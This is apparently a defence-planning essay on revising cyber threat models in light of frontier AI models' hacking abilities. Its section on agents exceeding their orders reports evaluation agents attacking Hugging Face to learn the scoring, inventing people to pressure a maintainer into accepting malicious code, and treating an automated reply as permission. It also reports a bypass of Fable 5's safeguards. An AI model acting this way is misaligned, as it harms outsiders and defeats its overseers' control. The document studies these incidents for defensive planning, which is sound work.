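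The scenario was set in 2027, when a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had grown into a cyber war against American military networks. The adversary used AI to launch wave after wave of attacks, each adapted to the Army's defences, faster than human defenders could respond. The organisers asked the executives for AI agents that could improve the Army's defence, and for ways to overcome the weaknesses caused by mixed networks, old systems and uneven modernisation.

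*Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (Axios, 2026) reports that participants talked at length about how newer models speed up the search for flaws, and about ways to lure and manipulate an enemy's agents. Eubank left with 19 points to work on, none of them a product. He told reporters that the most important was for the Army to decide how much risk to accept from agents that act on their own (Breaking Defense, *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*). His staff began drafting a "risk continuum" that would allow agents more freedom in some situations than in others. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, suggested that commanders might accept more risk in a war than in peacetime. He said that AI already helped the Army detect intrusions, and that the Army now needed agents that could also stop them.

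The Army planned to give tools to two cyber defence units and run trials of 30 to 90 days. It later prepared Project Griffin, a wider call to industry for agents that respond to attacks, according to the military communications association AFCEA.

Planners should be cautious about drawing conclusions from the exercise, which was a seminar where each executive made suggestions and officers asked questions. Nobody simulated the fighting. The organisers wrote the fast, adaptive adversary into the scenario, so the exercise is not evidence that such an adversary exists. The executives also work for companies that could sell the Army what they recommended. The exercise was most useful for exposing a gap in the Army's rules, which did not say when an agent may act without a person's approval.

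Eubank also told reporters that something the Army had expected in 12 to 18 months "has arrived today when it comes to AI and agentic AI". He had just said that the Army was only beginning to work out how to defend its own AI, so his remark covers the arrival of capable agents in general. He did not say that an enemy had attacked the Army with them. Still, the Army's forecast was wrong by a year or more, and other plans probably relied on similar forecasts.

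### Old software, weapons and classified networks

The threat model needs separate entries for old software and unusual software, although some planners treat both as protection because they assume few attackers know them well. An outdated version of a common operating system is well documented, and its maker may have stopped fixing it. The Five Eyes agencies call such systems "easy targets" and "strategic liabilities". The software inside a particular radar may be just as old, but few people outside the manufacturer have seen it, and Schneier and Lie expect language models to do worst on software of this kind.

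The latest models have some difficulty with hard real-world targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes results on FrontierCyber, a benchmark that may require a model to find a new flaw or use a known one in a realistic configuration. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges, and it found and used several zero-days that Sol missed, including some in widely deployed software and mobile systems. But most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top category.

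How much protection obscurity gives also depends on who is attacking. A criminal group has no copy of the radar's software to study. A foreign state may have captured a radar, bought one from a third country or stolen the code from a contractor, and it could then run agents on its copy for months without anybody noticing. A careful entry would count obscurity as a barrier to criminals but give it very little weight against a state.

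Weapons are seldom reachable from the internet, but they depend on other computers for maintenance records, mission data, software updates and timing signals. Many of those computers run ordinary commercial software, in which AI finds flaws most easily. An attacker can keep an aircraft on the ground by altering a maintenance record, without changing its flight software. Planners should therefore include in a weapon's threat model every system that sends it data, and note which of those systems an outsider could reach.

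For classified networks, planners rely on separation from the internet and on strong internal security. AISI's tests in April did not include a well-protected network. In December it published results from Zero Energy, a cyber range it had spent five months building with advice from the NCSC. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not build in a route through it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

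GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. The exact 95% interval for GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is about 74% to 100%, so chance does not explain the difference from The Last Ones, where Mythos Preview's best result was 6 of 10. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

The test conditions favoured the models in some ways. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI tested them without their cyber safeguards, and a set-up error gave them more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended, though no login credentials. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought the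 simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

If planners have assumed that strong internal controls will stop an intruder, the result gives them good reason to assume only a delay. The length of the delay matters less than whether somebody is watching, since a network that nobody monitors overnight or at weekends gives an agent more time than a typical run needed. For classified networks, separation from the internet therefore matters more, and so do the ways round it, such as a disloyal employee, a contaminated storage device or an update from a compromised supplier.

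### Working out who attacked

Analysts identify attackers partly by their skill. If an intruder used an unknown flaw in an operating system, analysts suspected a state, because few others could do it. That inference weakens once other groups can buy the same ability.

Suppose a ministry sees ten intrusions a year that use previously unknown flaws, nine by states and one by criminals. An analyst who blamed a state whenever an intrusion used such a flaw would be right 90% of the time. If states carry on as before but criminals, with the help of AI, also manage nine a year, the same analyst would be right only half the time. Technical sophistication can already mislead analysts, as it did with the Voidlink malware, which looked like the work of a professional team.

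The intruders who broke into Hugging Face in July turned out to be AI agents from one of OpenAI's tests. An analyst who had looked only at the victim and the methods could easily have suspected a hostile state.

Other evidence is still useful. Analysts can look at which victims the attackers chose, what they took, where the money went and whose servers they used, and an intelligence service may have a human source. Developers' records of what customers ask their models to do are a newer kind of evidence, but they don't cover attackers who run an open-weight model themselves.

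A government may not publicly name an attacker even when it has good evidence. In December an AI-assisted attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions kept benefit claimants out of many of its online services. On the fifth day the government had still not said who was responsible, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish report. Ministers may have known and kept quiet, so outsiders can infer little from the silence about how hard the attack was to trace.

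### Deterring attackers who may not have a name

Deterrence by threat of punishment works only if the attacker expects to be identified. An attacker who stands to gain $5 million and would lose $20 million if caught should hold back whenever the chance of being caught is above 25%. If AI lowers that chance from 50% to 20%, the expected penalty falls from $10 million to $4 million, and deterrence fails even though the punishment is as severe as before. Real attackers do not calculate this precisely, and states have rarely deterred one another from spying in any case.

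Uncertainty about the attacker also makes retaliation riskier. A government that is 50% sure which state attacked it has an even chance of punishing the wrong one, and in a crisis between nuclear powers that could start a war. Mandia expects fear of American retaliation to keep most hackers from attacking essential services. His argument is strongest for groups whose governments and leaders American agencies already know, and much weaker for a new group of three people with an open-weight model.

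A memorandum from the Trump administration allows private companies to carry out offensive operations against criminal hackers but not against "state-associated" groups. Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a contributor to *Beneath the Surface*, writes that some groups in Russia belong to the state, some consist of government employees who commit crimes in their spare time, and others are criminals who occasionally do the state a favour. She suspects that the memorandum may encourage China and Russia to form ties with hackers to protect them. Separate entries for "state" and "criminal" groups are therefore of little use to planners. An entry should instead say what is known about a group's ties to the state and how sure the analysts are.

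Deterrence by denial, in which an attacker gives up because the attack will probably fail, does not require the defender to know who the attacker is. A planner who has lost confidence in attribution should therefore give it more weight.

### The attacker still has to get in

Speaking about access, Nick Polk of the White House budget office told the May conference that "strong identity still is really critical." Identity controls check who is logging in and limit what each account can do. They include passkeys, which thieves cannot steal with a deceptive email as they can a password, and separate accounts for administrators.

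The AISI results support Polk. The Astra models solved Zero Energy from a starting point inside the network, and AISI also plans to test them from outside, because nobody yet knows how well they would do from there. AISI also says a real attacker would have to gain initial access and avoid or act faster than any security team.

Controls that keep attackers out of a network become more valuable when models make attackers more effective once inside. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting in and then a 30% chance of reaching the target, so 1.5% of attempts succeed. If a model raises the second figure to 90%, 4.5% succeed. Halving the chance of getting in cuts the success rate by 0.75 percentage points without the model and by 2.25 points with the model.

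Identity controls do little to stop attacks that exploit a flaw in software that has to accept connections from strangers, or that arrive as malicious code in a trusted supplier's update. Attackers can also persuade people to give them access, and AISI found in July that AI agents will try this without being asked.

### Agents that exceed their orders

Older threat models describe people who mean harm. OpenAI wrote in September that, for a model as capable as Astra, it had to guard against both malicious users and the model itself acting without authorisation. Several incidents in 2026 show why threat models need a separate entry for unauthorised action by the model.

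In the largest incident, the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an OpenAI cyber evaluation that was supposed to keep them isolated. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. It judged that they attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI had not ordered the attack and Hugging Face had done nothing to become a target, so a planner who looked for an enemy with a motive would have missed both the attacker and the victim.

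AISI found its own case on 28 July, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a research system. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation that ran seven models 122 times on two cyber ranges. The testers had switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

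In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July.

Both of Sol's actions came from a single run. The other nine runs were Mythos 5's, about one in five of its 43. That rate does not reliably predict future behaviour, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI also cannot say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

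AISI offers several explanations. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it seem impossible without going out of bounds. Nobody had told the agents to leave outside people and systems alone. But some agents went out of bounds even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. No agent tried to break out of the sealed test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

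Other cases look more like errors than disobedience. In a test at Irregular, a fictional target shared its name with a real website, and a mistake had left the test connected to the internet. An OpenAI model attacked the real site, apparently taking it for part of the simulation, according to OpenAI (2026). Anthropic has confirmed four incidents, all in tests by one evaluation partner, in which Claude had been told it had no internet access when it did. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and read files that were not public.

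To measure how often this happens, AISI switched off the cyber filters again and put agents in a simulated environment where they could attack targets outside the scope of their task without harming anyone. GPT-5.5 never completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others will install), whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2% (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

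Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. AISI's main reservation about the test is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI thinks Astra might try the same thing in reality, but says OpenAI's standard safeguards should block it.

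OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, Astra's behaviour led to about half as many serious warnings as Sol's, according to the OpenAI report on the model's safety. OpenAI also found Astra much less likely to take destructive actions in ordinary office work, such as deleting data or getting round controls. Both sets of results can be right, because a model can be more careful with routine work and still go further beyond its permitted limits when given a difficult hacking task with its filters off.

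### What this means for forces that use agents

AISI's test resembles an offensive military operation more closely than OpenAI's coding tasks do. A military hacking agent would have orders to attack, difficult targets, and relaxed filters. Cyber Command's chief AI officer, Novotny, says that existing military rules cover the danger to civilians. He told Axios that if the command trained a model to attack a whole country's networks, it would know beforehand about the hospitals and schools there. He said the command would check that the model followed instructions and would never release a tool without a human in control.

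AISI's results give reason to doubt that written rules are enough on their own, because Astra sometimes attacked targets that its instructions had excluded. Human approval protects civilians only if a person with the time and knowledge to refuse reads each request. An officer who approves hundreds of requests an hour offers little more protection than AISI's automated reply. Careful review conflicts with the Army's wish for agents that respond faster than people can, and the "risk continuum" will have to specify which takes priority in each situation.

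Good behaviour is harder to rely on when a force runs many agents. If it runs 500, each doing one task a day, and an agent exceeds its orders once in 10,000 tasks, the force will have about 18 incidents a year. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, testers would need to run about 30,000 tasks without an incident, and those tasks would have to resemble the real ones.

Planners can describe a force's own agent much as they would a disloyal insider, since both have legitimate access. The agent's entry in the threat model should list the systems it can reach, the accounts it holds, what it could do if it ignored its instructions, and who would notice and be able to stop it. Planners should give more credit to limits built into the network than to limits written into the agent's instructions. After its own incident, AISI similarly says that good containment should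 not depend on the model choosing to respect it.

An AI agent that strays into a neutral country's network would look to that country like a deliberate attack. Planners could make the same mistake about a foreign agent. If one damages an ally's hospital, the government that deployed it may have ordered the attack, or it may have ordered something much narrower and lost control. Analysts used to infer a state's intentions from the targets it hit, but now they also have to consider whether it lost control of the agent.

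### An invented entry for a supply depot

A depot issues fuel, ammunition and spare parts to a brigade. It keeps its stock records on a 15-year-old program that no longer gets updates, and suppliers log in from outside to confirm deliveries. Since the summer, an AI agent has drafted the depot's orders.

The worst outcome in the old entry is a network that stops working, which staff would notice at once. In *Claude Mythos Preview and the Erosion of Cyber Defense* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Travis Veillon, a logistics specialist at the US Army Corps of Engineers, describes a more dangerous outcome, in which systems stay on while corrupted data sends fuel to the wrong place and delays resupply. His scenario is a hypothetical war, and he cites no case in which this has happened, but a depot's threat model should cover it because staff may trust false figures for days.

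In the old entry, planners expected 2 serious attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success, which gives an average of one successful intrusion every five years. In the revised entry, they allow for 4 to 12 attempts a year, each with a 10% to 25% chance of success, which gives 0.4 to 3 successful intrusions a year. Everything in the table is invented, including the figures.

| Part of the entry | Old entry, 2024 | Revised entry, December 2026 | Reason for the change |
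|---|---|---|---|
| Likely attackers | Two foreign intelligence services | The same two, plus criminal groups with AI agents | More groups can find and use flaws |
| Serious attempts a year | 2 | 4 to 12 | Agents make small targets cheap to attack |
| Chance of success per attempt | 10% | 10% to 25% | Models are better at the steps after entry |
| Successful intrusions a year | 0.2 | 0.4 to 3 | Product of the two rows above |
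| Way in | Stolen password or a supplier's connection | No change | An attacker still has to get in, so suppliers' logins matter more |
| Time to install fixes | 30 days, judged adequate | 30 days, judged too slow for anything a supplier can reach | Attackers may need only days to build an exploit |
| Old stock program | Protected, because few outsiders know it | Weak point, with no fixes available | A state may have a copy to study |
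| Time for staff to react after entry | Several weeks | Less than a day, including nights and weekends | Agents can cross a well-protected test network in hours |
| Worst effect | Network stops for three days | Network keeps running with false stock and delivery figures | Staff may act on false figures before anyone checks the shelves |
| Identifying the attacker | A zero-day points to a state | Skill alone identifies nobody | Criminals may have the same tools |
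| Deterrence | Fear of retaliation restrains both services | Restrains the two services, little effect on unknown groups | Unknown groups may not expect anyone to identify them |
| Depot's own ordering agent | No entry | Could place false orders or contact outside systems without permission | Agents exceeded their instructions in several tests in 2026 |
| Confidence and next review | Moderate, in two years | Low, in three months or after a major new model | Capabilities change between reviews |

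## Choosing what to do before the uncertainty is settled

After revising a threat model, planners still have to decide what to do about the AI model, and their estimates are usually too wide to settle the question. A government can restrict the model, use it to patch its own systems, use it to attack others, or wait for better evidence. By the end of June 2026, American officials had restricted Anthropic's models, used one of them to patch government systems and reportedly explored using it in attacks.

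### Decision rules for weak probabilities

If planners trust their probabilities, they can calculate the expected loss from each action and choose the one with the lowest. Otherwise, they can use other decision rules.

Planners can prepare for the worst credible case by choosing the action whose worst credible outcome is least bad. They can also minimise the largest regret, where regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best action would have in the same circumstances.

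RAND researchers developed a third approach, robust decision making, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts use a computer to test each plan against many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and redesign it to cope with them. They want a plan that does reasonably well in most futures, even if it is not the best in any of them.

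In an invented example, a government must decide what to do about a new model that is already on sale. A weak model would help attackers little, but a strong one would let many more of them break into important networks. The government can wait for better tests. It can leave the model on sale and use it to patch government systems. Or it can take the model off the market for everyone, including defenders. Costs are in millions of dollars and include precautions and damage from attacks.

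| Action | Cost if the model is weak | Cost if the model is strong | Highest cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Patch | 40 | 110 | 110 | 40 |
| Restrict | 90 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

A planner who prepares for the worst case restricts the model, because restricting it never costs more than $100 million. A planner who minimises regret chooses patching, which costs at most $40 million more than the best action. A planner who compares expected costs and puts the chance of a strong model at 10% waits, because waiting has an expected cost of $20 million, compared with $47 million for patching and $91 million for restricting.

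The expected costs also show how precisely a planner needs to estimate the chance of a strong model. Waiting has the lowest expected cost if that chance is below about 31%, patching from there to about 83%, and restricting above that. A planner who can say only that the chance is between 35% and 80% knows enough to choose patching.

Analysts use robust decision making to test the assumptions behind the table, such as the assumption that staff install fixes in time. If late fixes meant that the $40 million patching programme prevented only $30 million of the $200 million in damage, patching would have a total cost of $210 million with a strong model. Its largest regret would rise to $110 million, more than that of either other action. Analysts would then look for a plan that works better when fixes are late, such as giving the model to vetted defenders first, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing.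 If that plan cost $55 million with a weak model, $105 million with a strong model and prompt fixes, and $140 million with a strong model and late fixes, its largest regret would be $55 million.

Each rule has a weakness. The worst-case rule depends on which scenarios the planner considers credible. If the worst of these is a theft of the model that costs $500 million whatever the government does, every action has the same worst case and the rule gives no basis for choosing between them. Regret depends on which actions are being compared, so adding one that nobody would take can change the ranking of the others. Robust decision making takes the most work, and planners still have to decide what counts as "reasonably well".

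### Restricting the model: the June directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick.

The letter barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using either model without a government licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. This included foreigners inside the United States, among them Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality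 at once, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, and Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) describes the directive as a significant new application of export powers. Some specialists doubted that the law allowed it. According to Freifeld and Shepardson's Reuters report, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, AI companies generally let customers use a model remotely without sending them a copy, and the export rules do not cover remote access.

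Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, while Reuters reported that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries could deploy the models. Both reports can be right if his letter named a danger without giving evidence that it was imminent. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

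The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

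If that is correct, the uplift from this bypass was close to zero. Anthropic had a stake in the result, but others could repeat the test because the models were publicly available. The government's argument is that a successful bypass, like a successful hack, shows only the minimum an attacker could do. A trick that gets a harmless task past a filter might also work for a dangerous one, and as of 12 June nobody had ruled that out.

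Anthropic has since started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for such findings. The proposed scale scores a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different attack tasks it enables, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily someone could learn of it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first two measures. It might score higher on the third, because it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The scale would let assessors compare bypasses, although the companies drafting it sell the models being assessed.

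Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the directive had not gone through review by other departments, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler said this kind of letter did not need their approval. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that CAISI, the civilian testing centre, was responsible for such assessments. The Pentagon therefore had no formal vote on a restriction that Lutnick justified by citing the threat from foreign military intelligence.

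The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Customers regained access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted more harmless coding work. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

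The directive is a fairly clear case of planning for the worst. The best argument for it is that the government could undo it within 18 days but could not take back anything a foreign service had learned from the models. That argument is weaker if, as Anthropic found, the foreign service could have learned the same things from Kimi K2.7. The directive also harmed defenders, because Mythos 5's only users had been partners working on defence.

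The same month, the government chose a milder restriction for OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It asked the company to limit the release to a small set of approved customers, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), and OpenAI agreed. CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default". In the table's terms, this restriction is closer to giving vetted defenders the model first than to taking it off the market.

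### Using the model to patch one's own systems

The Pentagon was already using Mythos Preview to patch government systems by May. In MeriTalk's *Pentagon CTO Says Anthropic Won't Be DOD Vendor*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, described this as the model's purpose "across the government".

Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian official for cyber policy, and Michael both expect defenders to gain from such models. At a conference in early May, Michael argued that AI could fix decades of neglected government software, and so do "what we should have been doing for the last 20 years" (Breaking Defense, *Top Pentagon tech officials optimistic Mythos-style AI tools will improve cyber defense*). Sutton said the first word she thought of when she saw Mythos was "success". In DefenseScoop's *Amid concerns sparked by Mythos, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief*, she adds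 that these tools can help programmers write code with fewer flaws. She also says that taking days or weeks to fix a flaw will no longer be acceptable, and wants it done in minutes or seconds.

Patching has low regret in the table because a fixed flaw is closed to every attacker, including those without AI, so the work has some value even if the new model turns out to be weak. But staff have to test and install every fix. If a model finds 200 real flaws a month and staff can fix 50, after six months they will have fixed 300 and have a list of 900 that remain open. The force has to protect that list from foreign intelligence services, fix the most dangerous flaws first, and perhaps limit the search to what it can repair.

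Sutton acknowledged that the department has "a lot of legacy systems", which will make fast patching hard. Michael acknowledged that attackers can exploit flaws faster than before. Neither claimed that defenders would benefit automatically, so their view is better read as an argument for spending money on repairs.

Both officials also said Anthropic's lead would be short. Michael expected similar models from OpenAI, xAI and Google within a year or so, and Sutton predicted something better than Mythos within six months. Michael had reason to play down the model, because he was defending the Pentagon's break with a company whose chief executive he had called a liar. But GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview in many of AISI's tests, and GPT-6 Astra appeared within Sutton's six months. If one company's lead lasts only months, restricting its model gives defenders only a few months, which help only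 if they use them to patch.

### Using the model to attack

In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was working with Mythos on offensive operations. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) relays a claim by two people familiar with the arrangement that the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. According to *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026), the agency used the model first on its own systems, then on Microsoft's, and then began to explore offensive uses.

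The reports don't establish that the NSA has attacked anyone with Claude Mythos. Paganini says it is unclear whether Anthropic's engineers work on live operations or only on adapting the model, and Curry uses the word "exploring". The Tom's Hardware headline, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, is more definite, but the article relies on the same Financial Times story. According to that story, the agency's reasoning is that it expects America's adversaries to use such models themselves.

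That expectation is reasonable, but it supports patching at least as much as attacking. Breaking into a Chinese network does not close a flaw in an American one, though it may reveal what a Chinese service is planning. Offensive use also has drawbacks that patching does not. The victim may recover the exploit and reuse it. An agent may go beyond its orders, as agents did in several tests in 2026. The NSA would also depend on a supplier that the Pentagon has labelled a supply-chain risk.

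Paul Lyons, Sutton's deputy, is the strongest public advocate of a larger change. In CyberScoop's *Pentagon cyber official calls advanced AI 'revolutionary warfare'*, he said that models like Mythos will "fundamentally change warfare as we know it" and that a mainly defensive posture is "a losing strategy for America". He also said that the department was still working out what legal authority it needed to use such models.

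Lyons pointed to Venezuela and Iran as places where cyber operations had already helped American forces. Neither example is evidence about frontier models in particular, and the Venezuelan one is disputed. President Trump and others attributed power cuts during the operation against Nicolás Maduro to a cyberattack, but experts told CyberScoop that the physical attacks alone could explain them (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). Lyons may be right about the future, but planners should not treat these operations as a measurement of it.

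The Pentagon has been moving towards offence anyway. *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 2 September that officials had previewed a strategy emphasising offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry, while the military reorganised its cyber forces. Such previews are good evidence of priorities, but they reveal little about what commanders will be allowed to do, which depends on orders, legal authority and money.

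Three weeks later Sutton told a conference that commanders' demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply we have" and that expanding the options available to them was her only priority. She also warned of risks specific to AI, such as tampering with the data a model learns from. Commanders who are short of operators have a strong reason to adopt a tool that lets each one do more, which may lead them to read uncertain test results too favourably. Planners can guard against this by having someone who does not run the operations assess the model.

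The Army is adopting AI agents gradually. Its cyber command began training them for a few jobs in April and has since extended them to defence, network security and attack, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). Lieutenant General Eubank said in October that a human still checked all the work. His staff ask whether an agent can do each task alone, and they give it more freedom as it proves reliable. Robust decision making often produces plans like this, which start small and expand as evidence arrives. Eubank's evidence comes from the Army's own network, so it is more useful for judging defensive agents than for judging how an agent would behave on an enemy's network.

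### Fixing a flaw or keeping it for use

Whenever the NSA finds a flaw with Mythos, it has to choose between keeping the flaw open for attacks and getting it patched, which usually means telling the software's maker. The US government makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017. "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in a flaw.

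An agency that learns of a flaw that is new and not publicly known submits it to a secretariat at the NSA. Other agencies then have five working days to say whether they have an interest in it. They weigh the harm the flaw could do to American users, its value for intelligence, military or police work, and the effects on companies and on relations with other countries. If they cannot agree, a review board votes. The government normally tells the maker within seven working days of deciding to disclose a flaw. If it keeps the flaw secret, the board reconsiders the decision at least once a year.

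A flaw kept secret may also leak. The NSA kept a Windows exploit known as EternalBlue, reportedly for more than five years, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Microsoft had issued a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Both WannaCry and NotPetya used the exploit to spread.

The decision therefore depends heavily on how likely somebody else is to find the same flaw. RAND's Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart studied more than 200 exploits for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) and estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a given stock of zero-days in a year. That estimate dates from when skilled people did the searching. If several governments and criminal groups run similar models over the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws, because copies of a model tend to look in the same places.

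Suppose a flaw is worth $100 million a year to American intelligence and would cause $1 billion of damage at home if an enemy found it. If the yearly chance of discovery is 5.7%, keeping the flaw secret costs an average of $57 million a year, so it is worth keeping. Above 10%, the government does better to disclose it, and at 40%, keeping it secret would cost $400 million a year. Nobody has published the yearly chance of discovery for flaws that AI finds, and estimating it would be one of the most useful things a defence establishment could do. Testers could do this by running two different models over the same software and counting how many flaws both report.

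AI also strains the process by increasing the number of flaws to review. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence reported that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, but gave no figure for those the government kept. If Mythos found 2,000 serious flaws and the agencies discussed each for half an hour, they would need 1,000 hours, or 25 full working weeks. Reviewing a kept flaw once a year may also be too slow when the chance that someone else has found it changes within months. The board could handle the volume by disclosing flaws by default and discussing only the exceptions.

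The charter exempts some flaws that security researchers find and intend to disclose quickly. It also allows agreements with foreign governments or private companies to limit what the process covers. Both provisions matter more when companies do much of the searching. Executive Order 14409 set up a government clearing house for software flaws, and Anthropic has promised to take part in it. The clearing house would work better with a published rule against agencies keeping reported flaws for attacks, because companies that suspected this was happening would have a reason to report fewer flaws.

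### What the officials disagree about

In April an unnamed administration official accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and told Axios that the company was using Mythos to find sympathetic people in government. The same official said the government had a duty to evaluate every model to see how far the technology had advanced. The accusation is about Anthropic's motives, so someone could accept it and still think the model was dangerous.

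How much the accusation should matter depends on the decision rule. Suppose a planner puts the chance of a strong model at 40% and lowers it to 20% after deciding that Anthropic has exaggerated. With the costs in the table, the action with the lowest expected cost changes from patching to waiting. A planner who minimises regret or prepares for the worst would not change anything, because those rules don't use the probability. Marketing that exaggerates the likelihood of the danger therefore wouldn't affect these planners' choices, but exaggerated estimates of an attack's damage could still mislead them.

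Michael, Sutton and Lyons agree that the models are powerful and differ mainly about what to do with them. Michael and Sutton emphasise repairs, though Sutton also wants more offensive options. Lyons thinks a force that only defends will lose. Limited money and trained staff restrict how far the department can pursue both repairs and offence, so the disagreement will be clearer in its budgets than in speeches.

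Some security specialists disputed the danger itself, but most other outside critics of the June directive have objected to how the government decides. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the directive came ten days after an executive order that ruled out compulsory licensing of AI models. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Kessler answered that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. Flexibility helps a government respond to threats it did not foresee, but a company that doesn't know what triggers a ban may become reluctant to report its own model's weaknesses.

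### The costs of guessing too high and too low

The "missile gap" of 1957 to 1961 is a well-documented overestimate. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, US intelligence judged that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in the 1960 presidential election. American satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and in September 1961 a new estimate put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25, when the United States was already ahead.

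Analysts had made the mistake partly because they had seen very little of actual Soviet production, so they estimated what the factories could produce. The highest figures came from the US Air Force, which would have operated many of the missiles built in response. Planners assessing AI face both problems. Tests measure what attackers could do with a model, which may be much more than they are doing. Many of the people who describe the danger also sell protection against it.

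The overestimate added to the pressure to expand the American arsenal, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Historians disagree about how much the supposed missile gap contributed to this buildup, since the Kennedy administration kept expanding the force after learning that there was no gap. After the error was corrected, American forecasts through much of the 1960s usually underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy, as the strategist Albert Wohlstetter showed in 1974.

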